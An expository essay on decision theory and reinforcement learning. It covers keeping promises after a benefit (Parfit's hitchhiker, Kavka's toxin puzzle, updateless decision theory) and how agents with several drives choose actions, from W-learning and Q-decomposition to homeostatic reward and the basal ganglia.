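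## Can a reward maximiser keep a promise after it has had the benefit?

An agent has good reason to protect its plans from its own second thoughts if it thinks slowly or if its preferences reverse. Some promises are hard to keep even without these problems, because the benefit comes first. Suppose the neighbour lets the care robot charge from her socket at four, and in return the robot promises to bring her medicine at five. By five the battery is full, and the robot keeps that charge whether or not it makes the trip. If its reward covers only charge and ratings, making the trip just lowers its reward by 2 points.

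The neighbour would not have offered her socket if she had foreseen this. The robot does better at four if it is the kind of robot that will deliver, but by five it is better off not delivering.

### When the best plan stays best

This conflict can't arise in an ordinary MDP, because of a result known as Bellman's principle of optimality. Take the best policy for a whole task and any situation that it might lead to. According to the principle, what the policy does from that situation onwards is also the best thing to do from there. To see why, write the expected return as

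*A* + *P* × *W*,

where *P* is the probability of reaching the situation, *W* is the expected value of what the agent does from then on, and *A* covers everything else. If a different continuation had a larger *W*, the agent could adopt it and raise the total, so the original policy could not have been the best. The agent can therefore recalculate as often as it likes, and the rest of its plan will always be at least as good as any alternative.

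The argument assumes that a new continuation leaves *A* and *P* unchanged. This holds in an MDP, because the chance of reaching a situation depends only on the environment and on what the agent does beforehand. But if somebody decides how to treat the agent by predicting what it will do later, *P* also depends on the continuation. A continuation with a larger *W* can then make the agent less likely to reach the situation.

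### The hitchhiker

The best-known example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver is a stranger. She offers him a large reward to drive her home, but she can't pay until they get there. She also can't lie convincingly, so he can tell whether she will pay.

Suppose that the rescue is worth 100 to her and the payment is 10. The driver stops only for people he expects to pay, and he reads a traveller's disposition correctly with probability *p*. A traveller who is disposed to pay gets 90 if he reads her correctly, and one who is not disposed to pay gets 100 if he misreads her. Being disposed to pay is better when

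90*p* > 100(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 100/190, or about 0.53. With *p* = 0.9, the first traveller can expect 81 and the second only 10. Refusing to pay raises *W* from 90 to 100 but lowers *P* from 0.9 to 0.1.

For a rescue worth *R* and a payment of *c*, the threshold for the driver's accuracy is *R*/(2*R* − *c*). If *R* is 100, the threshold is 0.67 for a payment of 50 and 0.91 for a payment of 90, so the driver has to be a better judge of character when the traveller has more to gain by cheating him. If she would pay $1,000 and values her life at $1,000,000, he only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

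Once she is home, however, keeping the money is worth 10 more to her than paying. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* applies this case to an agent that follows causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it can cause. Such an agent knows it will refuse to pay once it is home, because refusing can't put it back in the desert, so the driver leaves it there.

The traveller's problem differs from temptation because her preferences never reverse. Both in the desert and in town, she prefers a free ride to a paid one, and a paid ride to staying in the desert. Discounting at a constant rate, or not discounting at all, would not help her.

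### An intention with no reason to act on it

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents a case without the driver's interest in being paid. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you pass, you will have the money hours before you are due to drink. You are then free to change your mind.

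In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you are offered a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You would happily accept the illness for the money. But you know that by the afternoon drinking can't affect the payment, so you will have no reason to drink. If you plan to take the money and then change your mind, you don't intend to drink. Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions based on reasons for action, not orders we can give ourselves at will, so we can no more intend whatever we like than believe whatever we like.

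Storing the entry "drink the toxin" would therefore not be enough to earn the prize. If the agent would ignore the entry in the afternoon, an accurate scanner would find no intention. A robot with a filter like IRMA's might pass, because the filter could keep it from reconsidering. But Kavka's contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, and installing a filter just to win the prize looks similar.

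Gratitude or fairness could give the traveller a reason to pay, since the driver has done her a service and wants his money. Nobody wants the toxin drunk for its own sake, so anyone who thinks a rational person would drink it has to rely on the earlier intention alone.

### Changing the consequences

The simplest response is to choose afresh at each step and plan with that in mind, as Strotz advised. This leaves the reward, decision rule and architecture unchanged, but with *p* = 0.9 the traveller can expect only 10. A defender can say that she has made no mistake, since the driver rewards a disposition she doesn't have. That may be true, but it doesn't help a designer whose robot is stuck in the desert.

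A traveller who chooses afresh in town can still arrange beforehand to be penalised for refusing to pay. In Kavka's story, the victim's son suggests that the victim sign an agreement to give all his assets to his least favourite political party if he doesn't drink the toxin. The contract rules this out too, but a traveller with a phone could make a similar agreement. Any penalty above 10 makes paying the better choice in town. This precommitment is meant to convince somebody else, whereas the kind discussed earlier protected an agent from its own later impatience.

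Reputation can supply the penalty without a contract. Suppose *q* is the chance that the traveller will need another rescue from a driver who has heard how she behaved. Refusing gains her 10 now and loses her 90*q* later, so she pays if *q* is above 1/9. This fails if everyone knows which ride will be the last. She has no reason to pay for that ride, so nobody gives it to her. She then has nothing to lose by refusing to pay for the ride before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier ride, back to the first.

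A designer can instead build the penalty into the agent's own reward, by deducting more than 10 for leaving a debt unpaid while the flag that records the promise is set. The agent then prefers to pay once it is in town, and a driver who can read its disposition will stop for it. This is consistent with Bellman's principle, because the continuation with the largest *W* is also the one that gets the agent home. For an artificial agent this may be the best solution, and it changes only the reward. As before, the designer has to know how large the penalty must be. The harder question is what an agent should do if its reward includes only the ride and the money.

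### Choosing a disposition

David Gauthier argued that even an agent concerned only with its own benefit should keep its promise after it has had the benefit. Parfit (2001) sets out this argument in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* in order to attack it. Gauthier reasoned that if we broke our promises whenever doing so benefited us, other people would notice and exclude us from agreements that benefit everyone. It would be best to seem trustworthy without being so, but Gauthier thought that we are too "translucent" to keep up the pretence, so we do better to be trustworthy. He then claimed that if a disposition is the best one to have, it is rational to act on it, even when the act itself makes us worse off.

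Gauthier called this constrained maximisation. The agent still wants as much as possible for itself, but it maximises by choosing a disposition instead of choosing each act. His theory changes the decision rule but not the reward.

Parfit objects that useful dispositions can lead to terrible acts. In his example, two people on a desert island can each tell what the other really intends. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to blow them both up. The victim's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, whom there is no point in threatening. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bully threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. It was rational for the victim to become someone who ignores threats, but it hardly seems rational to ignore this one and die over a coconut.

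Gauthier changed his view in response, and Parfit considers a further change that he might make. The three versions give different verdicts:

| It is rational to act on a disposition if | Refuse the coconut? | Pay the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| the agent had good reason to acquire it | yes | yes |
| the agent still has reason to think that acquiring it made her life better | only if it brought enough benefit earlier, such as saving her life | yes |
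| the agent has reason to think that having it now makes her life better | no | only if she still needs it, for instance to get another ride |

The last version avoids the absurd death but no longer supports paying. Parfit points out that trustworthiness benefits us while we are negotiating an agreement, but not always when we have to keep it. If the traveller could break her promise quickly and secretly, she would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to do so.

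Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* quotes a passage in which Gauthier compares the agent's life with how it would have gone had she "not made any commitment". The traveller passes this test, since she is at home with 90 when she could have been in the desert with nothing. Someone who drinks the toxin also passes, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. The test does not support carrying out a failed threat if doing so leaves the agent worse off than if she had never made the threat.

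Parfit objects more generally that the benefit comes from the disposition, not the act. The driver stopped because the traveller was disposed to pay. Her payment is only an unwelcome side effect of that disposition, so the disposition's usefulness doesn't make paying rational. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, similarly denies that the rationality of intending to drink the toxin makes drinking it rational.

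A designer can accept Parfit's objection and still build an agent that pays. Parfit agrees that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition that it would be irrational to act on, and the driver only cares whether he gets his money. But the objection matters if the agent can change its own dispositions, because an agent that thinks it irrational to pay will remove the disposition to pay when it reaches town. The disposition then needs the same protection as the flag that the robot was able to lower, so the architecture has to change too.

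### Keeping to the plan

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice concerns particular plans. A resolute agent adopts the plan with the best prospects and later acts on it because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise prefer something else by then. The traveller decides in the desert to pay and, once home, treats the matter as settled. This changes the decision rule, because an earlier evaluation now determines a later choice, and it requires the agent to remember the plan. A filter like IRMA's could keep her to it, but the reason would no longer be to save thinking time, since the traveller would have to pay even if she could recalculate instantly.

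Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, objects that this understates our agency when we act and treats us more like machines locked into a plan. The objection has less force for a robot, which is already a machine. It also needn't apply to every form of resolution. Andreou (2022), in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, considers whether it can be rational to act against one's preferences when a beneficial deliberative procedure allows it. A person could follow such a procedure while fully aware of what she was giving up.

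Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, wants to explain why it can be rational to resist temptation without requiring people to follow every plan they have made. He imagines someone with a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner, because a second would spoil her work afterwards. During dinner she briefly values a second glass more than stopping at one. He thinks an earlier policy normally gives way to a present evaluation, since we base our policies on our evaluations. But she knows that she would later regret drinking the second glass and would be glad to have refused it, and this can undermine the authority of her present evaluation.

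Holton's version of the condition is that you will be glad at the end of the plan if you stick to the resolution, and will regret it if you don't. The wine policy meets this condition, but drinking the toxin doesn't, because with the money already in the bank you would not look back and wish you had made yourself ill. Bratman also accepts what Holton calls the linking principle, that you can't rationally form an intention you now think you should abandon when the time comes. So you can't rationally intend to drink the toxin either. Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, finds this appeal to later regret a particularly compelling solution to the puzzle.

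The traveller also fails Bratman's condition if she cares only about the ride and the money, because she will not regret keeping the 10. If guilt would outweigh the 10, she has a reason to pay, but then the guilt has changed her reward and she needs no special rule. Bratman's condition therefore supports resisting a passing desire, but not paying for a benefit already received.

The regret condition may also be too strict for other commitments. Holton describes Yuri, who is in love with both Tonia and Lara and commits himself to whichever he is with. Everyone involved agrees that he should choose one and stick with her. But if he has a contented nature, he will regret neither choice, and if he has a discontented one, he will regret both, so either way he fails half of the condition. Hinchman's *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) also offers a counterexample to Bratman's account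 and replaces that account with one based on trust in oneself.

To make an artificial agent apply Bratman's test, a designer would change its decision rule and leave its reward alone. The agent would have to predict how it will later evaluate the outcome, and let that prediction override its present ranking of the options. A part that does this fits the definition of a regulating component, though a designer could instead build the prediction into the agent's ordinary estimates of value.

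### Choosing a whole policy

An agent following updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses a single policy covering every situation it might face. It picks the policy with the highest expected value as judged before it observed anything. Once in town, it follows that policy rather than choosing the act that is best at that point. The traveller therefore compares 81 with 10 in town, just as in the desert, and pays.

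This changes only the decision rule. The reward is still the ride minus the payment. The agent doesn't need to store a plan or stop itself from recalculating, because it gets the same answer each time it recalculates. It also doesn't need to have thought about the problem in advance. A traveller who had never considered what she would do if stranded could work out in town which policy would have been best and follow it, as long as the driver could foresee that she would.

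An updateless agent need not pay every driver who gives her a lift. Suppose that once in town she can tell whether her driver picks up everybody or only people he expects to pay him. Refusing to pay drivers who pick up everybody doesn't make the others less likely to stop, so the best policy makes an exception for them. A plan to pay whoever stops would lack this exception unless she had thought to include it.

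But Parfit's coconut is a problem for this theory too. Let freedom be worth 100, slavery 0 and death −1,000, and suppose that the bully threatens a known threat-ignorer only by mistake, with probability ε. Ignoring threats is the better policy if

100(1 − ε) > 1,000ε,

that is, if ε is below 1/11. When the mistake happens, an updateless agent refuses the coconut and dies. It can't add the exception "unless the threat is real", because the bully would then make real threats every time. Whether this counts against the theory depends on which moment one judges it from. In advance the policy offers the best prospects, and once the threat has come it is a disaster.

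The theory also requires a lot of computation, because the agent has to estimate how other people respond to its whole policy. The agent needs reasonable initial probabilities as well. If it wrongly assumes that drivers can read faces, it will pay them and gain nothing by it.

An ordinary reinforcement learner may not find the best policy even after many rides. Let *x* be the probability that it pays in town. With *p* = 0.9, suppose the driver stops with probability 0.1 + 0.8*x*, so the expected return is

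*J*(*x*) = (0.1 + 0.8*x*)(100 − 10*x*).

The slope of *J* is the sum of 0.8(100 − 10*x*), from the driver's response, and −10(0.1 + 0.8*x*), from the payment. At *x* = 0.5 these terms are 76 and −5, so paying more often raises the return. But a standard policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely when higher rewards follow it, treats the environment as fixed, so it includes only the payment term and learns to stop paying. A learner that estimates the value of each action in town makes the same mistake, because it compares 90 for paying with 100 for not paying.

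A reward maximiser can learn to pay without a regulating component if it tries out whole policies and compares their average returns, and if the driver can respond to each policy it tries. Under those conditions, paying has the higher average return. If the maximiser later goes back to choosing the best action in each state, it will stop paying.

### Agents that stop re-evaluating

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, tested what happens when some agents stop weighing costs and benefits once they have a target. They define a willed agent by its distance from a set *G* of target states:

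*D*(*s*) = the smallest distance from state *s* to any state in *G*.

At each step the agent takes the action that it expects to leave *D* smallest, regardless of reward. Huang and colleagues change the agent's architecture as well as its decision rule. They describe will as a mechanism that operates on top of other decision rules, and in their simulations an agent can start in the willed mode and later switch to maximising reward.

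Huang and colleagues' main experiment was a version of the stag hunt, a game in which players can catch small prey alone or larger prey together. They put 20 agents on a 20-by-20 grid with 3 stags and 20 hares. An agent that catches a hare gets a reward of 1. Catching a stag takes at least θ agents on the same square, who share a reward of 5θ, so each gets 5 if exactly θ take part. Each agent can catch only one animal per episode.

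The reward-maximising agents infer the others' targets from their movements, simulate 15 possible futures and choose the target with the best average reward. The willed agents simply head for a stag. Replacing some of the maximisers with willed agents had the following effects on the group's payoff:

| Hunters needed (θ) | Effect of more willed agents |
|---|---|
| 2 | harmful, because maximisers coordinate easily and willed agents can't adjust |
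| 3 to 4 | a small number helps, but too many do harm |
| 5 to 6 | the payoff rises steadily with their number |
| 7 or more | no improvement until their number reaches a critical mass |

Will often worked better when it was temporary than when it was permanent. In ten-step episodes where every agent was equally persistent, the group did best at intermediate difficulties when agents kept to a stag for about half the episode and then began maximising. Agents whose will was permanent sometimes kept chasing a stag that others were about to catch.

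When Huang and colleagues searched for the best mixture of more and less persistent agents, they also found that the most persistent earned less than the least persistent at most levels of difficulty. They compare this strong will to altruism because it helps the group but leaves the agent worse off.

In a simplified model of a very large population, a minority of willed agents can lead reward maximisers to cooperate. Suppose the reward for hunting stags is 5 times the share of the population that hunts them, while the reward for hunting hares is always 1. Hunting stags is then better once more than a fifth of the population does it. If willed agents who hunt stags make up more than a fifth, the maximisers will hunt stags too, because it gives them a higher reward.

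This makes the stag hunt a poor model of the hitchhiker. A hunter who expects enough others to come does best by coming too, so nobody gains by deserting after the others have done their part. The traveller, however, gains by refusing to pay. Huang and colleagues also analyse the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always brings a higher reward, and there the willed agents keep cooperating while all the maximisers exploit them. In such a game, will is not enough unless the other players also recognise and reward it, as the driver does.

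### Targets the agents chose themselves

The willed agents in these tests pursued targets that the experimenters had given them. In a further experiment, the agents used reward maximisation to choose a target and then pursued it without replanning. Four hunters were needed for a stag, and each hunter's share was either 10 or 50. These are some of the average group payoffs, scaled so that different conditions are comparable:

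| When the agents plan | Share of 10 | Share of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| at every step | 0.607 | 0.716 |
| at regular intervals, on 10% of steps | 0.505 | 0.724 |
| during the first 10% of steps | 0.562 | 0.684 |
| once, at the start | 0.510 | 0.782 |

Planning once was the best strategy when stags were worth 50, but it did much worse than planning at every step when they were worth 10. Huang and colleagues take the first result as support for resolute choice. They argue that agents that keep re-evaluating overreact to random noise and abandon joint hunts too early, and that a fixed target makes an agent predictable to others.

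Another possible explanation is the agents' initial beliefs. At the start, each agent considers all 23 animals equally likely to be any other agent's target. The chance that at least three of the other 19 have chosen a particular stag is then about 5 per cent. Ignoring distance and competition for hares, going for that stag is worth a little over 2 when the share is 50, which is more than a hare, but less than 0.5 when the share is 10, which is less than a hare. Agents that plan only once may therefore set off for stags in large numbers when the share is 50, before they can see how few others are coming. If so, part of their success comes from choosing without that information, not from persistence. This would also explain why agents that watched for the first tenth of the episode before fixing their targets did no better than those that planned at every step.

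Such persistence could also come from the way agents learn, without a separate will. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) describes two agents that repeatedly play a stag hunt without knowing the payoffs. They settle on the better outcome when they learn slowly and are prone to mistakes.

A reward maximiser that chose among whole policies could do at least as well as Huang and colleagues' agents. "Plan once and then head for the target" and "replan at every step" are both policies. A designer who compared their average returns would choose the first when stags are worth 50 and the second when they are worth 10, scoring 0.782 and 0.607 respectively. The maximisers in the experiment chose only their next target and never compared policies. Their simulations modelled the other agents as heading for targets of their own, but not how those agents might respond to a more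 predictable partner.

However, these scores are for groups in which every agent follows the same strategy. An agent that maximises only its own reward might prefer to stay flexible and let others persist, since the most persistent hunters usually earned less. A designer can avoid this by rewarding each agent for the group's total or by choosing one policy for all of them. The traveller can't leave the commitment to someone else, because the driver judges only her when deciding whether to stop.

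## Do competing drives need an arbitrator?

The drives within one agent share a body, unlike the hunters in a stag hunt, who can each go their own way. The agent therefore has to settle on one action even when its drives favour different ones, and an arbitrator is one way to do this.

Suppose a hungry and thirsty animal can walk to a berry bush, a melon patch or a stream. Each drive has its own action values, which estimate how much reward will follow from each action by that drive's standard:

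| | Berries | Melons | Stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Thirst | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 5 | 8 | 5 |

If the animal adds the drives' values for each action, it goes to the melons. If it follows the drive with the highest single value, it goes to the berries or the stream, depending on how it breaks the tie, even though the melons are nearly ideal for both drives. It also misses the melons if each drive only names its favourite action. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoid this problem by having each drive report a value for every action.

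In *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995), the drives compete for control, and the drive with the most to lose wins. Each drive learns from experience how much worse it does when the agent follows another drive, and bids that amount. Humphrys's paper on a hypothetical house robot explains that action values contain the necessary information, because they show which actions a drive can compromise on and which it can't.

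In the table above, each drive would lose 5 if the other won. The three rules pick different actions if hunger instead rates the berries 10, the melons 9 and the stream 7. The highest-value rule picks the berries, because hunger's 10 is the largest single rating. W-learning picks the stream, because thirst would lose 5 if the animal went to the berries, while hunger would lose only 3 if it went to the stream. Adding the ratings still picks the melons, which total 13, compared with 10 for the berries and 12 for the stream.

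All three rules require the drives' numbers to be on a common scale. If a designer measured food in units a tenth the size, hunger's original values would become 50, 40 and 0, and every rule would choose the berries, although the animal's needs had not changed. So whichever rule she uses, the designer has to decide how much food is worth how much water.

### One reward for several needs

She can also make that decision earlier by combining the needs into one reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines reward as whatever brings the body closer to its ideal state. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews the theory and its extensions.

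Each bodily variable *h*ᵢ, such as water or temperature, has a set point *h*ᵢ*. A single "drive function" measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

*d*(*H*) = (Σ |*h*ᵢ* − *h*ᵢ|^*n*)^(1/*m*),

where the designer chooses *n* and *m*. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers *d*. With *n* = *m* = 2, *d* is the ordinary straight-line distance. An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water is at distance 5. Eating 3 units brings it to distance 4, for a reward of 1, while drinking 4 units brings it to distance 3, for a reward of 2. If the animal weren't thirsty, the same meal would earn 3, so in this model thirst makes food less rewarding.

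Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward amounts to keeping the body as close to its set points as possible over time. Write *d*ₜ for the distance at step *t*, and suppose the animal ends at its set points. Most of the terms in the discounted total of rewards then combine, leaving

Σ γ^*t* (*d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁) = *d*₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γ^*t* *d*ₜ₊₁.

The animal can't change *d*₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later distances small. With γ = 0.9, eating first yields 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and drinking first yields 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, so it drinks first. The proof needs discounting because with γ = 1 the last term disappears and every route to the set points yields *d*₀, however long the animal stays hungry on the way.

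Such an agent can also accept a small deviation now to avoid a larger one later. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that hears a bell before it is exposed to cold. It learns to shiver at the bell, which raises its temperature before the cold arrives. It does this without an arbitrator because its only standard is that one distance.

### When adding values changes nothing

Russell and Zimdars give each drive its own reward and its own learner. An arbitrator adds up the learners' values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Under two conditions, this agent values every action exactly as a single-reward agent would.

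The first condition is that the total reward is the sum of the drives' rewards, *r* = *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ. The other is that each drive evaluates the policy π that the whole agent actually follows. The value of action *a* in state *s* for drive *i* is then

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*ᵢ,₀ + γ*r*ᵢ,₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ,₂ + …],

where the agent takes *a* now and follows π afterwards. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so adding these equations over all the drives gives

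Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …] = *Q*(*s*, *a*),

which is the value a single-reward agent would calculate for the same policy.

The equality also holds while the agent is learning. In a standard method called Sarsa, each drive moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the next action the agent actually takes:

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + α[*r*ᵢ + γ*Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*)].

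Adding these updates across the drives gives the Sarsa update for the total reward. If both agents store their values in tables, start with the same totals and have the same experiences, their totals will match after every step. Russell and Zimdars conclude that separate Sarsa learners learn the best policy for the whole agent.

In this design, several drives and an arbitrator give the agent no behaviour that a single reward couldn't produce. But the result doesn't cover every set of drives. If hunger and thirst discount at different rates, their sum may not match any single learner with a constant γ, and the agent's preferences can reverse over time, as they did for Kurth-Nelson and Redish's many small learners.

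### A drive that expects to be in charge

Q-learning, another standard method, replaces the value of the next action the agent takes with the highest value available to the drive, max over *b* of *Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *b*). Each drive then evaluates actions as if it alone would control every later step.

Suppose the animal finds a pear just before it has to choose between the berries, melons and stream. The pear is worth 4.5 to each drive, or 9 in total, but stopping to eat it means missing the other three. If the animal walks on, it will choose the melons and get 8, so with no discounting it should eat the pear. But a hunger learner that assumes the animal will choose the berries values walking on at 5, and a thirst learner that assumes it will choose the stream also values walking on at 5. The sum is 10, so the animal leaves the pear and gets 8. Russell and Zimdars warn that separate Q-learners lead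 to worse behaviour overall for this reason.

A drive can avoid the mistake only by predicting what the whole agent will do, which may depend on the other drives. This limits how much a designer can simplify each learner. Russell and Zimdars say that in some cases separate learners need far fewer states and actions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain why this would save so much computation in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*. If each of three drives depends on a different feature of the world with 100 possible values, a single learner must handle a million combinations, while three separate learners have 300 states between them. But if the choice between food and water depends on thirst, a hunger learner that ignores thirst can't always predict where the agent will go next.

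Zhang and colleagues accept this loss of accuracy to model people walking through a room in virtual reality. Twenty-five participants followed a path and, depending on their instructions, collected blue spheres or avoided red cubes. The model gives an object worth *r* at distance *d* the value *r*γ^*d*, as if the person would walk straight to it, and adds up these values. With rewards and discount factors fitted to each participant, it predicted their routes with high accuracy. A sum of short-sighted values can describe human walking well, but this doesn't show that the brain has a separate learner for each task.

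### Changing drives too often

An arbitrator that compares only current needs can do much more harm. Suppose an animal's food and water are twenty steps apart, hunger and thirst each grow by 0.1 per step, and each mouthful reduces one of them by 1. The animal always serves the greater need. It starts beside the food with a hunger of 10 and a thirst of 9.5. One bite reduces its hunger to 9, so it leaves for the water and arrives with a hunger of 11 and a thirst of 11.5. One sip reduces its thirst to 10.5, so it walks back to the food and arrives with a hunger of 13 and a thirst of 12.5. Both needs are now greater than when it started, and it will keep going back and forth until it dies.

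This animal needs some form of persistence. A designer could keep a drive in control until its need falls below a set level, or penalize the agent for switching, as Harb and colleagues did with options. But a single-reward learner could also learn to persist if its state includes both needs and its position, and it looks far enough ahead to account for the walk. It would then assign a low value to leaving the food after one bite. So the animal's trouble comes from a poor method of choosing, and isn't evidence that it needs a separate rule to hold it to its choice.

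### Separate learners against one network

If summed values can match a single reward, separate learners are useful only if they learn faster or cope better with change. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using a grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent saw the nine squares around it and the levels of its four bodily needs. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The agent had to learn during a single run of 30,000 steps.

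One agent was a single neural network trained on a combined homeostatic reward. The other, modular agent had four smaller networks, each rewarded for one need, and chose the action with the highest value summed across them. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters, and each small network received the same inputs as the large one. Dulberg and colleagues tuned the settings for the single network and reused them for the modular agent, which should have favoured the single network.

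They reported three advantages for the modular agent:

- *Exploration.* Both agents began by acting at random and did so less and less, until only 1 per cent of their actions were random. The single network did better when this phase was longer, up to the maximum tested of 10,000 steps. With a phase of one step, the modular agent did as well as the best single networks or better.
- *Speed.* With a random phase of 5,000 steps, the modular agent stabilised its four needs first. The single network overshot its set points and took longer to settle.
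- *Robustness.* Halfway through the run, the researchers fixed one level at 20, which neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept its other three needs stable, while the single network let them drift and did not clearly recover. These were averages over 50 trained agents of each kind.

The explanation for exploration is plausible. When hunger leads the agent to the food, the thirst learner also learns what is there. Each learner explores while the agent is satisfying another drive, so the agent depends less on random actions.

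The robustness result is harder to interpret because the four separate rewards don't add up to the single network's reward. Dulberg and colleagues set *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, so the single network's distance was the square root of the sum of each need's deviation from its set point raised to the fourth power. A level stuck at 20 is 15 above its set point and adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to that sum. If one other need is off by 1, correcting it lowers the distance from √50,626 to √50,625, for a reward of about 0.002. The reward would be 1 if the stuck level were at its set point too. With separate networks, the one responsible for that need still receives 1, because its reward doesn't depend on the stuck level.

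Fixing the level therefore reduced the single network's reward for looking after this need by a factor of about 450 and gave it an unfamiliar input. Its failure may come mostly from the shape of its reward. To test this, one could train the single network on the sum of the four separate rewards, the condition under which Russell and Zimdars' result applies.

The modular agent also used Q-learning, so each of its networks estimated the value of actions as if it would control every later step. The agent did well anyway, perhaps because the best discount factor for the single network was only 0.5. At that discount factor, a reward four steps away counts for a sixteenth as much as an immediate one, so errors in predicting later steps do less harm. The same agent might do worse in a world that requires planning further ahead.

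Dulberg and colleagues extended the comparison to various environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Modular agents again explored without extra randomness, coped better with changing environments, and kept satisfying their needs as the number of needs grew. The researchers attribute these advantages to exploration and more efficient representations, and suggest that the advantages may explain why people have long described themselves as having several selves.

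Independent replications would help establish how general the advantage is. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) discusses the modular agent but uses a single agent for its own two-resource problem. It doesn't compare the two designs, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the advantage.

### A selector in the brain

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, are the best-known candidate for a biological arbitrator. Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed in 1999 that these structures work as a central switch. On this view, many systems in the brain compete for the same muscles, and the basal ganglia hold all of these systems back by default and release the one with the strongest signal.

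Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward Bases* that the standard account of what this circuit learns can't explain how quickly preferences change with bodily needs. In that account, dopamine neurons send the basal ganglia one general signal, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and the circuit uses this signal to learn a single value for each situation. The paper describes an experiment in which rats learned that one lever came with sugary juice and another with extremely salty water. When researchers then put the rats into a state resembling salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced, they immediately approached the salt lever. A learner with a single value for each situation would have kept avoiding that lever until it had tasted the salt again.

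In Millidge and colleagues' model, the brain learns a separate value *V*ᵢ for each kind of reward and weights it by the present need *m*ᵢ:

*V* = Σ *m*ᵢ*V*ᵢ.

If the salt lever has a value of 5 for salt, and the weight on salt rises from −1 to 2, the lever's weighted value goes from −5 to 10 without new learning. In the berries and melons example, the animal would choose the melons unless one need had more than four times the weight of the other.

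As long as the weights stay constant, this model gives the same values as a single-reward learner, for the same reason that Russell and Zimdars' sums do. But eating reduces hunger, and the formula uses the animal's present hunger to calculate the value of all future food, including a second helping when the first will leave the animal full. A homeostatic learner whose state includes its hunger can account for this change, but it has to learn the value of food at different levels of hunger.

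The model predicts that different dopamine neurons respond to different kinds of reward. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from a monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. Some neurons responded more to signs of food and others to signs of drink, though the neurons also encoded how much the monkey valued the reward overall. The recordings cover only 19 neurons in one animal, so Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary. They also note that researchers still debate whether the brain computes value in the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives these signals. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to how the brain adjusts learned values to bodily needs.

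If these accounts are right, animals have an arbitrator that responds to the state of the body. But a circuit can give salt more weight when the body lacks it without evaluating whether the animal ought to want salt.

### Does the arbitrator need aims of its own?

The conclusion from this research that agents need a regulator could mean that separate learners help, that something must combine their outputs, or that the component that combines them must have its own aims. The evidence differs for each claim.

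Dulberg and colleagues' simulations give some support to the claim that separate learners help, most clearly with exploration. A single network can get part of this learning advantage by acting at random for longer. The rats' response to salt suggests that separate learners also allow preferences to change immediately, but Millidge and colleagues mention other ways to do this, such as planning with a model of the environment.

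We don't need an experiment to show that something must combine the drives' outputs, because the agent has only one body. Even addition counts as a regulating component under the definition used here, because it can override the hunger drive's preference for the berries. But a defender of the single reward can accept an arbitrator that only adds, since she also has to combine the needs and does so in the reward.

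*Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) compares eight methods of choosing between drives, from centralised and cooperative schemes to competition among selfish learners. Neither the theory nor the experiments support the claim that the arbitrator must have aims of its own. Adding up the drives' values for each action requires no such aims, and W-learning selects a drive by comparing the drives' own losses. A competitive scheme still needs a rule for picking the winner, but that rule has no reward to maximise.

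Dulberg and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sum with a learned arbitrator, another reinforcement learner that changes the weights on the drives as circumstances change. It might learn to give thirst more weight when the animal passes a rare stream. The arbitrator needs a reward. If that reward is the total of the drives' rewards, the arbitrator only satisfies the drives better than a fixed sum does. If the designer rewarded it for something else, such as being on time, it would have an aim of its own. She could get the same aim by adding punctuality to the sum as another drive, unless she wanted a limit that no amount of the other rewards could outweigh, which would require a rule other than addition.

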